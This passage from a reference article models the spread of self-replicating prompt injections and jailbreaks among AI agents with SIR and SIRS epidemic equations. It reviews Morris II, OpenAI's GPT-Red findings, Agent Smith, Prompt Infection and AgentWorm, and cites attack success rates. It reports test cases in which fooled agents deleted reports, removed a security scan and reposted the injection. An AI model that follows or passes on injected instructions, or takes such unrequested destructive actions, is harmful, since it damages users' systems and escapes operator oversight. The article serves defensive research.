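# Can SIR-type epidemic models with waning immunity predict the spread of prompt injections and jailbreaks between AI agents?

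## How an instruction copies itself between AI agents, and what an SIR model is

A self-replicating instruction is text that makes an AI system do something its user did not ask for and pass the same text on to other systems. Three security researchers built the first well-known example in 2024, and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, disclosed several more in September 2026. All of them ran in test environments. Because the text moves from host to host roughly as a virus does, some researchers describe its spread with epidemic models, particularly the SIR model, which sorts a population into susceptible, infected and recovered members. How much that model can predict about AI systems is an open question, and the answer depends partly on how the copying works and what the equations assume.

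### Agents, injections and jailbreaks

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a mailbox, a folder of files or a company's chat system, so that it can act as well as answer. For example, the browser agent described in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) views webpages and clicks and types in the user's browser, much as the user would.

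Everything a model reads reaches it as text in one place, its context, including the user's request, emails and webpages. Developers train models to give the user's words more weight than a stranger's, but the separation is imperfect, so an AI system can follow an instruction hidden in material it reads as if its user had given it. Such an instruction is called a prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) illustrates the typical case, in which a user asks for help with a task and the AI opens a website where an attacker has left instructions.

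A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training forbids. It differs from a prompt injection, though people often confuse the two. The person who jailbreaks a chatbot is normally its user, who is trying to get around the developer's rules. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the agent does something the user never asked for, which may be as ordinary as sending an email. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has separate sections for the two. One text can be both, for example if it arrives inside an email and also gets the model past its safety training.

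OpenAI also uses "prompt injection" in a wider sense. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the company calls it direct injection when a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, and indirect injection when instructions are planted in material that reaches the model through a tool. Only indirect injections can spread between agents without a person typing them in each time, so from here on "prompt injection" alone means the indirect kind.

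### The four steps of transmission

An injection becomes self-replicating when it includes an instruction to reproduce itself. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade press article, gives a full account of a simple example from OpenAI. A user asks an assistant to answer an email from a personal trainer's office and to book the next session for Thursday at five. The email contains a hidden instruction to reply in Spanish and quote the whole message. The agent does so, which copies the hidden instruction into its reply. If the recipient also has an agent and it opens the reply, that agent receives the same instruction.

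The harm amounts to some unexpected Spanish. But the example has all the parts that a damaging version would need.

**The instruction arrives.** The text has to be in something the agent will read. According to TechRepublic, emails, webpages, uploaded files, code repositories and the responses of other tools can all carry it. For spread between agents, the important case is material that another agent wrote.

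**The agent follows it.** Agents usually don't follow an injected instruction. In OpenAI's tests of the three GPT-5.6 models, indirect injections succeeded on average in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, but Sol failed on only about 0.05% of direct attacks. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured the newer GPT-6 Sol's robustness to indirect injection at 97.13%, so about 2.9% of attacks got through. These attack success rates are the share of trials in which an attack achieved its defined goal. They apply to OpenAI's test environments and don't measure the chance of a breach in ordinary use. They also cover injections in general, most of which need not copy themselves.

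**The instruction stays somewhere.** In the Spanish example, it only has to stay in the agent's context while the agent writes one reply. After that the agent is clean again, although a copy remains in somebody's mailbox. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a review of prompt-based attacks, distinguishes injections that last for a single session from those that last longer. Some of the longer-lasting ones are in a store the agent searches when it needs information, and they take effect only if a search retrieves them. Others persist without depending on a search, and some are stored in a code repository. In AgentHopper, a demonstration from the review, the repository both preserved the instruction and carried it to the next coding assistant.

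**The agent sends the instruction on.** To do this, the agent needs a tool that writes to a place where other agents read. An assistant that can summarise a mailbox but cannot send mail cannot pass the instruction on, even if the injection succeeds.

Each infection in a chain requires all four steps, so defenders can break the chain at several points. A high success rate at one step is therefore weak evidence that the whole process will succeed.

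### Morris II and OpenAI's disclosure

Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi showed in 2024 that the steps could be combined. They named their worm Morris II, after the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine. They targeted email assistants that store incoming messages in a database and retrieve relevant ones when drafting a reply, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. In the version that Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* describes, a poisoned email enters the database. When the assistant retrieves it and passes it to GPT-4 or Gemini Pro, the model produces a reply that contains private data and the instruction itself. The recipient's assistant stores that reply, and the cycle can repeat.

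The researchers tested this on 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose emails became a standard research dataset. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), one configuration compromised a new assistant in about one of every five messages it generated. The recipient did not have to click on anything, but their software had to index, retrieve and process the message automatically. This shows that such a worm is feasible under favourable conditions and against models that are now old. The researchers did not observe one spreading through public email.

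On 25 September 2026, OpenAI published a post titled *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*. It had found these injections in June while training GPT-5.6 to resist attack. It mainly used GPT-Red, an automated red-teamer, which is a model that plays the attacker. GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes how the target model responds and tries again, as OpenAI explained in July. For these experiments, OpenAI gave the attacker the additional goal of getting the target to repeat the injection on a public output channel. Because OpenAI was looking for replication, the post doesn't show how often it would happen without that goal.

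The attacker found it in several settings. In one, the agent deleted a folder of reports and then copied the attack into a file. In another, the agent removed a security scan from a build script, the file that controls how software is assembled. A third attack led an agent through a series of messages on the workplace chat service Slack until it sent its own messages and reposted the injection. The email and file attacks came from a GPT-Red-style model built on GPT-5.4-mini, and the model they fooled was also built on GPT-5.4-mini. CBINEWS added that the Slack attack came from GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex and targeted another copy of GPT-5.5.

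Two limits of OpenAI's experiments matter for modelling spread. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls, and Cross (2026) points out in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that the published examples show one agent reproducing an injection, not a chain of agents. The experiments therefore tested whether an agent follows an injection and sends it on, but not whether a second agent would open the copy, obey it and copy it again. Other researchers have simulated outbreaks among many agents.

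According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件*, OpenAI said it published because the type of attack was new, not because an incident had occurred. "New" somewhat overstates it, given the Morris II worm of 2024. The more interesting change is that people had to devise that worm, while by 2026 a small model could find one by trial and error.

### The SIR model

William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published the SIR model in 1927 to describe epidemics of disease. It ignores nearly everything about individuals and keeps track of three fractions of a population: s, those who can catch the infection; i, those who have it and pass it on; and r, those who have had it and are now protected. The fractions add up to 1. Three equations give their rates of change:

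ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − γi

dr/dt = γi

The term βsi is the rate of new infections. An infected agent would cause β new infections a day if every other agent were susceptible. Only a fraction s are, so it causes βs, and multiplying by i adds up the new infections from all infected agents. The term γi is the rate at which agents leave the infected group, and every agent that leaves one group enters another.

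Each symbol has a fairly natural counterpart in a company that runs, say, a thousand email agents:

| Symbol | Meaning for a deployment of agents |
|---|---|
| s | Fraction of agents that would follow the instruction if they read it |
| i | Fraction that carry the instruction and send it on |
| r | Fraction protected for now |
| β, transmission rate | New infections per infected agent per day when all other agents are susceptible |
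| γ, cleanup rate | Rate at which infected agents lose the instruction; 1/γ is the average time they carry it |
| R0, basic reproduction number | Agents that one infected agent infects, on average, when all others are susceptible |

β combines the four steps of transmission. It is the number of copies per day that an infected agent sends and other agents read, multiplied by the chance that a reader follows the instruction and keeps it long enough to send it on. If any step always fails, β is zero.

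An infected agent causes β infections a day for an average of 1/γ days, so R0 = β/γ. The second equation can be written as di/dt = i(βs − γ). At the start almost every agent is susceptible and s is close to 1, so i grows if β is larger than γ and shrinks if it is smaller. An outbreak therefore grows only if R0 is above 1, meaning that each infected agent infects more than one other agent on average before it is cleaned up.

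Suppose β is 0.4 a day and γ is 0.2 a day, so that an agent carries the instruction for five days on average and R0 is 2 (the numbers are invented, and the calculations were made for this reference). The infected fraction at first doubles about every three and a half days. It stops growing when s has fallen to one half, because from then on each infected agent infects fewer than one other agent on average. By the time the outbreak ends, about 80% of the agents have been infected. If the operator finds infected agents faster and γ rises to 0.5, R0 drops to 0.8 and the outbreak dies out, but one infected agent still leads on average to a cluster of five, counting itself.

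The agent in the Spanish example writes one reply, to the address that the message came from, and its task ends. Unless that reply goes to several people, the agent can infect at most one other, so R0 cannot exceed 1 even if every agent obeys every time. An assistant of the Morris II type is more dangerous because it keeps the message and may retrieve it for many later emails. If one in five messages causes a new infection, R0 passes 1 once an infected assistant sends more than five messages to susceptible assistants before somebody cleans it. At 2.9%, the rate at which indirect injections succeeded against GPT-6 Sol, it would take about 35 messages. Both figures are again calculations for this reference, and the second is probably too low because it assumes that every successful injection also gets stored and sent on. An agent that handles customer support would send 35 messages much sooner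 than a person's assistant would on a quiet day.

### Cleanup and patching

An operator might call both cleanup and patching "fixing" the problem, but they enter the model in different places. Cleanup removes a stored instruction from an infected agent, for example by deleting the poisoned email from the assistant's database. This raises γ, which shortens the time each agent spends infecting others and so lowers R0. Patching protects an agent before any infection, for example by retraining the model so that it no longer follows that kind of instruction. OpenAI took this approach in response to its own finding, and now includes self-replication among the attacks that future models face in training.

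The basic SIR model doesn't include patching. To add it, we subtract ps from the first equation and add it to the third, where p is the patch rate, at which susceptible agents move straight to the protected group. Patching doesn't change β/γ, but it leaves fewer susceptible agents to infect. The number of infected agents falls once R0 multiplied by s is below 1. Preventing growth from the start therefore requires protecting half the agents before the instruction arrives if R0 is 2, or four fifths if R0 is 5.

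Some defences lower β without cleaning infected agents or making the model less susceptible. One that Cross lists is human approval before an agent sends messages in bulk, which reduces the number of copies that get out.

In the SIR equations, every agent that leaves the infected group becomes protected, as people do when they recover from measles. The analogy with disease is weak here because deleting a malicious email does not make an agent immune. If the same message arrives the next morning, the model may well follow it again. An agent becomes protected only if somebody patches it as well as cleaning it, and even then the protection may be temporary, since attackers can change the instruction and operators can change the model.

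There are three main views on how useful epidemic models are for AI agents. The most hopeful is that the models can forecast how far and how fast a self-replicating instruction will spread, if the rates of transmission, cleanup and patching are measured. A more cautious view is that these rates are too uncertain for forecasts, but the models can still identify the thresholds above which an outbreak becomes possible. The sceptical view is that the models are misleading because they assume immunity is gained and lost at fixed rates, while people patch deliberately in response to attacks.

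## Reinfection after immunity is lost: the SIRS model and its thresholds

The SIR model makes protection permanent, so every outbreak in it burns out. The SIRS model lets protection lapse, by adding a flow from the protected group back to the susceptible group (hence the second S). With patching included, its equations are:

ds/dt = −βsi + ωr − ps

di/dt = βsi − γi

dr/dt = γi + ps − ωr

The new symbol ω is the waning rate, the rate at which protected agents become susceptible again, and protection lasts 1/ω on average. If ω is 1/30 per day, a protected agent has roughly a one-in-thirty chance of losing its protection on any given day, however long it has been protected. The equations treat protection from a patch and protection after cleanup as identical, so both are lost at the same rate.

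*Waning Immunity Fails to Restore a Positive Epidemic Threshold on Power-Law Networks* (He, Dhara and Mukherjee, 2026) describes SIRS as lying between the SIR and SIS models. If ω is zero, agents never lose protection and the model is SIR. If ω is very large, agents lose protection almost as soon as they gain it, so they effectively go straight from infected back to susceptible, as in the SIS model. SIS fits an operator who deletes the malicious email but does not fix the agent that followed its instructions.

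### The endemic level and the critical patch rate

With SIRS an infection can settle at a steady level, the endemic level, instead of burning out. To find it, set the rates of change to zero. The second equation is di/dt = i(βs − γ), so the infected fraction holds steady when s = γ/β, which is 1/R0. This is true whatever the values of ω and p. The protected fraction is then whatever remains, 1 − 1/R0 − i, and putting that into the third equation gives

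γi + p/R0 = ω(1 − 1/R0 − i)

Collecting the terms in i gives the endemic level:

i* = [ω(1 − 1/R0) − p/R0]/(γ + ω)

Without patching, the formula means that a fraction 1 − 1/R0 of agents is infected or protected at any time. These agents divide between the two states in proportion to how long each state lasts.

Patching lowers i*, and i* reaches zero when

p = ω(R0 − 1)

This is the critical patch rate. To keep the infection from persisting, the mean time to patch an unprotected agent must be shorter than the mean duration of protection divided by R0 − 1. *Extending SIRS epidemics to allow for gradual waning of immunity* (El Khalifi and Britton, 2022) gives the same rule for vaccinating people, but adds the birth rate to ω because newborns arrive unprotected. Newly deployed agents could play the role of newborns here. If protection lasts 30 days on average and a company also replaces each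 agent with an unpatched one every 30 days on average, the required patch rate doubles for the same R0.

Suppose β is 0.6 per day and γ is 0.2 per day, so an agent carries the instruction for five days on average and R0 is 3. These rates are invented, and the values in the table were calculated for this report.

| Mean duration of protection | Endemic level without patching | Longest mean time to patch that still ends the infection | Patches a day per 1,000 agents at that rate |
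|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent (SIR) | 0% | Any steady patching works | – |
| 30 days | 9.5% | 15 days | 22 |
| 5 days | 33% | 2.5 days | 133 |
| None (SIS) | 67% | No rate is fast enough | – |

The duration of protection matters a lot here, although it does not appear in R0. All four deployments have the same R0, and their outbreaks look nearly the same for the first few days, because almost no agents have yet gained protection that they could lose.

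Patching that is too slow to end the infection still reduces it. The endemic level falls linearly as the patch rate rises. With 30-day protection and a mean time to patch of 30 days instead of 15, the endemic level is about 4.8%, half the level without patching.

For AI agents, it is probably more realistic to assume that patching gives protection and cleanup does not. The endemic level without patching is then 67%, however long a patch would have lasted. The critical patch rate is still ω(R0 − 1), because so few agents are infected near the threshold that it hardly matters whether they become immune or susceptible after cleanup. The threshold is therefore less sensitive to this assumption than the endemic level is. Both formulas assume a constant patching rate, but an operator may patch in response to an outbreak or patch every agent at once.

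*AgentWorm* (2026), a study of self-propagating attacks, uses the SIS extreme to project spread between AI agents. It assumes that each agent contacts five others per cycle and that operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle. Even for Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model in the study, with an attack success rate of 40%, the projected endemic level is about 95%. If operators clean half the infected agents per cycle, the same formula gives about 37%. If cleaned agents are also protected for ten cycles on average, the SIRS formula gives less than 5% (the last two figures were calculated for this report). The projection therefore depends heavily on how long protection lasts, which nobody has measured in such a system.

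### Waves of reinfection

The infected fraction overshoots the endemic level before settling there. In the example with 30-day protection, it passes 30% in the first wave, more than three times the endemic level, because nearly every agent is susceptible at the start. Once the wave has infected enough of these agents, the infected fraction drops below the endemic level. As agents lose their protection, the number of susceptible agents grows again, and a smaller wave follows.

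According to *Seasonal forcing and waning immunity drive the sub-annual periodicity*, a study of COVID-19, waves in the classical SIRS model always shrink like this, and the average duration of immunity sets the time between them. They shrink because immunity wanes at a constant rate. Of the agents that gained protection on a given day, some lose it the next day and others months later, so their return to susceptibility is spread out and the next wave has fewer agents to infect at once.

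How visible the later waves are depends on the duration of protection. For small swings around the endemic level, with β and γ as before, the waves come about 59 days apart if protection lasts 30 days, and each is only about 7% as high as the one before. In practice an operator would see one outbreak and then a plateau. If protection lasts a year, the waves come about 190 days apart and each keeps a little under half the height of the last. (These are again calculations for this reference.)

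The outcome can be quite different when immunity lasts a fixed time. Gonçalves, Abramson and Gomes (2009), in *Oscillations in SIRS model with distributed delays*, compared two versions of the model with the same β of 0.4 a day and the same average durations of five days of infection and 50 days of immunity. The waves died away when individuals recovered and lost immunity at constant rates, but went on indefinitely when every individual stayed infected for exactly five days and immune for exactly 50. These lasting waves were sharp peaks with little infection in between. The same formula gives an endemic level of about 4.5% in both versions, but infection never settles at that level in the fixed-length version.

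Nevermann and Gros (2024), in *How oscillations in SIRS epidemic models are affected*, found that when R0 is 2 and immunity lasts equally long for everyone, sustained waves begin once immunity lasts about eight times as long as infection. If agents carried an instruction for five days, immunity would have to last about 40 days. Immunity times don't have to be exactly equal, but the closer they are to that minimum, the less they can vary.

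Two deployments with the same R0 and the same average duration of protection could differ, with one having a steady, low level of infections and the other having repeated outbreaks separated by quiet months. A forecast would therefore need the whole distribution of protection times, which depends on what causes protection to lapse in AI systems.

The model's results also depend on whether immunity vanishes in one step or fades. El Khalifi and Britton compared the standard SIRS model with versions in which each person's immunity fades gradually, keeping the total amount of immunity equal. For an infection with R0 of 5, a week of infectiousness and a year of immunity, the endemic level was 1.6% in the standard model, 3% with linear fading and 4.9% with exponential fading. The vaccine supply needed to stop the infection was 55% higher than in the standard model with linear fading and 164% higher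 with exponential fading.

However, this comparison assumes that R0 is known. If someone instead estimates R0 from the endemic level, the standard model overestimates it, and El Khalifi and Britton found that the calculated vaccine requirement is then slightly higher than in models where immunity fades gradually. An operator who fits the standard model to a long-running infection therefore runs less risk of patching too little than one who estimates R0 from the first few days.

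### Contact networks

Everything so far assumes that any agent can infect any other equally easily. In a real deployment, an agent can infect only those that read what it writes. A contact matrix represents this with a row and a column for each agent, a 1 where two agents read each other's output, and a 0 everywhere else.

Its largest eigenvalue, λ, measures how well the network multiplies an infection. It can be found by repeated addition. Each infected agent starts with the number 1, for example, and every other agent with 0. At each step, every agent's number becomes the sum of its contacts' numbers. After many steps, the numbers grow by a factor of λ per step (on some networks the factor alternates, and λ is its average). If every agent has d contacts, each step multiplies the total by d, so λ = d.

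Now let b be the rate at which an infected agent infects one particular susceptible contact. The approximate condition for an infection to spread is

b/γ > 1/λ

Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues showed in *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) that this threshold is the same for SIS, SIR and SIRS on any network whose links run both ways. In effect, λb/γ replaces R0. The waning rate doesn't affect the threshold because nobody has recovered when an outbreak starts. It does matter once operators patch susceptible agents, because patching multiplies λb/γ by ω/(ω + p), the share of agents left susceptible when patching and waning balance. The simple model's formula for the critical patch rate then applies with the same substitution.

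The average number of contacts per agent is not enough to determine the threshold. Suppose that one hub agent, perhaps one that runs a shared mailbox, exchanges messages with 400 others that have no other contacts. If the hub starts with 1, each of the 400 others has 1 after one step, and the hub has 400 after two. The number grows 400-fold in two steps, or 20-fold per step on average, so λ = 20. In a ring, where every agent has two contacts, λ = 2. The average number of contacts is almost the same in both networks, since 400 links among 401 agents also give about two each. But the hub network passes the threshold when b/γ is above 0.05, and the ring only when it is above 0.5. If cleanup takes five days on average, these thresholds correspond to one infection per link every 100 days for the hub network and one every ten days for the ring (calculations for this reference).

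A group in which every agent reads every other is even more exposed, because λ then equals the number of agents minus one and grows with the group. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of AI trading systems, similarly multiplies the chance of success per reader by the number of readers. On a forum where every post reaches every other agent, even the most resistant model in the study passes the threshold once there are more than ten agents.

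The eigenvalue rule is exact only in an approximation that ignores correlations between neighbours. An infected agent's contacts include the agent that infected it, which may still be infected and so can't be newly infected. *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks* (2014) therefore treats 1/λ as a lower bound on the true threshold. An infection below 1/λ will die out quickly, but one slightly above it may or may not spread, so the rule is more reliable for ruling out an epidemic than for predicting one.

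The other is that reading often goes only one way. If the hub sends a newsletter to 400 agents that never write back, an infected hub can infect all 400, but the instruction spreads no further. λ for that one-way network is zero. Calculating λ as if all links ran both ways would greatly exaggerate the danger of a lasting infection, though not the damage from the single broadcast.

### How long an infection survives

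An infection that passes the threshold may still die out quickly, and on some networks temporary protection greatly affects how long it lasts. Mathematicians study the survival time, the time until no agent is infected, using random versions of these models where infections and recoveries happen by chance.

The basic test case is a star, a hub with n readers who have no other contacts. *Resistance is Futile* (Göbel, Klodt and colleagues, IJCAI 2025) compares three kinds of immunity on a star. When b/γ is below about 1/√n, the infection dies out in all three cases, in a time that grows only with the logarithm of n. (For 400 readers, 1/√n is 0.05, the same as the eigenvalue threshold.) Above that point, the expected survival time without immunity, as in SIS, grows faster than any power of n. With SIRS immunity, which is complete until it is lost, this time grows only as a power of n, no matter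 how infectious the instruction is.

Friedrich, Göbel and colleagues (2022) had explained why in *Analysis of the survival time of the SIRS process via expansion*. The readers can reinfect one another only through the hub. When the hub recovers and is immune, the infection survives only if at least one reader stays infected until the hub becomes susceptible again. If 400 infected readers each carry the instruction for five days on average, and the hub's protection lasts 30 days on average, there is about one chance in three that every reader is clean before the protection ends. If the protection lasts five days on average, the chance is about one in 400. Both figures were calculated for this report. The infection faces this risk of dying out each time the operator cleans and protects the hub.

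Protecting the readers matters far less than protecting the hub. *Optimal bound for survival time of the SIRS process on star graphs* (Lam, Nguyen and Yang, 2024) proves that the infection's survival time stays of the same order even if the readers never become immune, provided the hub does. An operator with few patches would do well to patch the hub first and give priority to renewing its protection.

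The third kind of immunity that Göbel and colleagues studied is complete right after recovery and then fades exponentially. Its average strength at every moment is the same as in SIRS, but the infection's survival time on a star again grows faster than any power of n, much as it does with no immunity. This happens because a hub with many infected readers faces many attempts at infection, and partial protection has to block all of them. For example, if protection blocks 97% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is about 95%. This is worrying for AI agents because defences against prompt injection usually lower the attack success rate without bringing it to zero. However, repeated copies of the same text may not be independent attempts, in which case the hub would be safer than this calculation suggests.

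In better-connected networks, an infection has many routes around an immune agent. An expander is a network in which every group of agents has many links to the rest. Friedrich and colleagues proved that a SIRS infection in an expander survives for a time exponential in the number of agents once b/γ is slightly above 1/d, where d is the typical number of contacts. Below 1/d, the infection dies out quickly. Göbel and colleagues extended the long-survival result to fading immunity. Temporary protection without further patching therefore reduces how many agents are infected at once but does little to end an infection in a well-connected network.

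Many real networks lie between these cases, with a few large hubs and many agents that have few contacts. He and colleagues proved in 2026 that, even with temporary immunity, the threshold on such networks shrinks to zero as the network grows, because a hub whose contacts include many other hubs can sustain the infection even while some of them are immune. *Reemergence of the Epidemic Threshold in SIRS Infections on Connected Stars* (Göbel, Klodt and Krejca, 2026) likewise showed that an infection that would die out on one star can last extremely long on a collection of stars with linked hubs. Before the proof by He and colleagues, physicists had long expected temporary immunity to help on these networks. *Collective versus hub activation of epidemic phases on networks* (2015) argued that it stops hubs from keeping an infection going on their own, so that on some of these networks an infection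 would have to exceed a definite threshold to persist, and simulations seemed to agree.

Both proofs concern what happens as the number of agents grows without limit, but a company's deployment is limited in size. The physicists' simulations were too, which He and colleagues give as part of the reason for the earlier mistake. For a thousand agents, the threshold seen in those simulations may therefore be the better guide. The proofs also leave out patching that responds to infection. *The effects of individual versus community-influenced isolation on SIS epidemic persistence* (2025) found that a variant with "vigilance" does have a threshold, unlike SIRS.

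### Chance extinction in small groups

The SIRS equations treat the infected fraction as a continuous quantity that can become arbitrarily small. But the number of infected agents is always a whole number, and when only one is left, the infection ends if that agent is cleaned before it infects another.

Outbreaks often die out by chance near the start. *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* gives the standard estimate of the chance of a major outbreak when one infected agent arrives in a large susceptible population, which is 1 − 1/R0. If R0 is 3, one introduction in three dies out by chance. With five independent introductions, the chance that all of them die out is (1/3)⁵, or about 0.4%. In 1,000 random SIRS simulations, *Simulation applications to support teaching and research in epidemiological dynamics* recorded 301 outbreaks that ended early. A single test in which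 a self-replicating instruction fails to spread is therefore weak evidence that R0 is below 1, and chance will do little to stop an attacker who can send the instruction many times.

An established infection can also die out by chance, at least in a small group. *Extinction and quasi-stationarity for discrete-time, endemic SIS and SIR models* (2020) shows that in the random models the infection always dies out eventually, whatever R0 is, but that when R0 is above 1 the average time to extinction grows exponentially with population size. For SIS, a formula in *Extinction of metastable stochastic populations* (2009) implies that each extra agent multiplies this time by roughly e^(ln R0 + 1/R0 − 1), or about 1.5 when R0 is 3.

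The average time to chance extinction grows quickly with the number of agents. With R0 of 3, an average infection of five days and no protection after recovery, an established infection lasts about nine months on average among ten agents and about 36 years among twenty (calculations for this reference). Among a thousand agents, chance extinction from the SIS endemic level is too rare to matter in practice. Temporary protection makes extinction more likely because it keeps the number of infected agents low. At an endemic level of 9.5%, a group of twenty has about two infected agents at a time, so a short run of chance recoveries is enough to end the infection.

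Waves also make extinction more likely, because few agents are infected in the trough between them. Gonçalves and colleagues saw infections die out in simulations even with 100,000 individuals when the swings were large. Among AI agents, an outbreak that has died out may start again, because a copy of the instruction can remain in a mailbox or code repository until an agent whose protection has lapsed reads it.

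## The case for forecasting agent outbreaks with epidemic models

The case for forecasting starts with the fact that researchers can repeat an infection experiment many times on the same AI agent, which epidemiologists can't do with a person. Researchers can restore the agent to the same clean state before each trial, show it the same message, and check its files afterwards to see whether it kept the instruction and sent it on. An injected instruction spreads when software copies text. Because that process is mechanical, researchers should be able to measure the instruction's transmission rate in the laboratory and put it into an epidemic model. If outbreaks among simulated agents then follow the curves the model predicts, outbreaks among deployed agents may do so too.

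### Agent Smith

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest simulation so far, with up to about a million agents that chatted in pairs about images. Each agent ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that reads text and images, and kept an album of up to ten images. In every round, the agents were paired at random. One agent in each pair picked an image from its album and asked about it, and the other answered and stored the image in its own album. The researchers then planted a jailbreak image. An agent that had the image tended to pick it for its next question, and a model that saw it tended to produce a particular harmful sentence.

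When an album is full, the oldest image drops out to make room for a new one. An agent can recover only in this way, and it can receive the same image again in the next round, so this is an SIS model. If c is the fraction of agents that carry the image, then

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

Here β is the chance that a carrier passes the image to a clean partner when the carrier asks the question, and γ is the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round. The equation divides β by two because only questioners pass images on, and an agent asks the question in half of its chats. In SIR terms, the transmission rate is β/2 and R0 is β/(2γ). The infection grows if β is larger than 2γ, then settles at an endemic level of 1 − 2γ/β. For example, if β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, 75% of the agents end up carrying the image.

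An outbreak grows exponentially at first, so the time it takes depends on the logarithm of the population. With perfect transmission and no recovery, Gu and colleagues calculated that infecting a billion agents would take only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

The equation's curve agreed with the curve from a simulation of 16,384 agents, but that simulation contained no language models. It generated infections and recoveries at random from fixed values of β and γ, so the comparison checked the algebra but didn't test whether the equation describes how real agents behave.

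The runs with real models allow a better test. In the largest, with 1,048,576 agents, the researchers saved computing time by planting the image in 1,024 albums, so about one agent in a thousand carried it at the start. In round 22, 96.23% of the agents produced the harmful sentence. We calculated 96.25% for this reference, using the round-by-round form of the equation with perfect transmission and no recovery. Ignoring recovery is reasonable in so short a run, because an agent adds an image only when it answers, so a ten-image album takes about 20 rounds to turn over. Runs with 16,384 and 131,072 agents started from the same infected fraction and reached 95.0% and 96.0% in the same round, which also fits the equation because it doesn't include population size.

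This extremely close agreement is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers programmed the agents to meet in random pairs, exactly as the equation assumes. The language models determined only the chance of transmission, which the image was designed to bring close to 1.

Changing the cleanup rate also had the expected effect. In runs with 256 agents, shrinking the album from ten images to two made carriers lose the image sooner, and the share producing the harmful sentence in round 16 fell from 78–90% to 44–56%. Some weaker versions of the image kept spreading, but most carriers no longer produced the exact sentence. The equation for c doesn't show this kind of failure, and counting only visible harm would have made the outbreak look small. The text injections that the researchers tried for comparison infected no agents.

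*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) uses a round-by-round version of the equation to analyse the same kind of system. Their defence has each agent search its own album for the harmful image and delete it, which raises γ in the model. The highest share of agents ever infected fell from over 95% to below 5.47%.

### A town of chatting agents

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) simulated a town of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents. The infection was a text instruction that one agent carried at the start. Each turn, the agents talked briefly in random pairs, and each agent later drew on a few of its memories when it talked to another.

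The infection reached all 10 agents in the smallest town after 4.7 turns on average, and all 20 in the next smallest after 6.3. The figure for 50 agents, calculated from the paper's percentages, is about 10.7 turns. The number of infected agents rose roughly exponentially at first and then levelled off, following the S-shaped curve that SIS equations produce.

The fit is looser than in Agent Smith. If the time to infect everyone is proportional to the logarithm of the population, going from 10 agents to 50 should multiply it by about 1.7 (again calculated for this reference). It rose by a factor of 2.3, which is still far less than the factor of five that one-at-a-time spread would give, so the result supports exponential spread. The remaining gap may well be chance, because in a small town the time to full infection depends a lot on when the last one or two residents happen to meet a carrier.

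In other runs, the infection disappeared after about three turns. The agents' memory system scores each memory for importance, and high-scoring memories come up more often in later conversations. In the runs where the infection spread, the instruction scored 10 out of 10. Where it died out, GPT-4o scored it about 2, other memories displaced it, and the agents stopped repeating it. The towns and the random pairing were the same in both cases. A forecaster who measured only how often agents obey the instruction when they first read it could therefore have predicted a full outbreak in a town where the infection died out.

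### AgentWorm's trials

Both of these simulations used purpose-built societies, whereas *AgentWorm* tested OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal agents that had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. The researchers ran unmodified copies on an isolated network and connected them through a simulated chat channel.

Each trial began with one infected agent and one clean one. It counted as a success only if the clean agent saved the instruction in its own configuration file, carried out a harmful task after a restart, and then passed the instruction on when replying to a routine message. The instruction could arrive through a webpage, an add-on package (which OpenClaw calls a skill) or a direct message. The researchers combined each of these three routes with each of three harmful tasks and ran 50 trials of every combination on each of five models, or 2,250 trials in all.

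The attack succeeded in 63% of trials, ranging from 40% on Kimi-K2.5 to 84% on Minimax-M2.5. The success rate varied more by route than by task. It was 82% through add-on packages, 55% through direct messages and 51% through webpages, while rates for the three tasks ranged from 57% to 69%.

These figures cover up to three attempts per trial by the infected agent, with up to eight conversational turns in each. On the first attempt alone, the success rate was 22% for Kimi-K2.5 and 62% for Minimax-M2.5. Repeated attempts raised the rate most for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 54% to 78%, and least for GLM-5, from 48% to 56%.

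In 90 further trials, the researchers restarted infected agents five times, and the instruction was still in the configuration file every time. These agents don't recover on their own, so an outbreak could last until something outside them removes the instruction.

The researchers also ran 90 chains of up to five hops, in which each newly infected agent had to infect the next. The success rate per hop was 96% for add-on packages, 86% for webpages and 74% for direct messages, and the chains averaged 4.8, 4.1 and 3.0 hops respectively. Packages and webpages deliver the same text at every hop, but a language model rewords direct messages each time, which gradually weakens the instruction. In single trials on Minimax-M2.5, the study's default model, direct messages had the highest success rate of the three routes, at 96%, so ranking the routes by those trials would have put the one with the shortest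 chains first.

The rates also depend on the software around the model. An adapted version of the attack through add-on packages succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with Minimax-M2.5 on Hermes Agent, a separately developed program, compared with 91% for the same route on OpenClaw.

### The projection to 40,000 agents

These success rates feed the SIS projection mentioned earlier, which covers 40,000 OpenClaw agents and gives each infected agent five contacts per interaction cycle.

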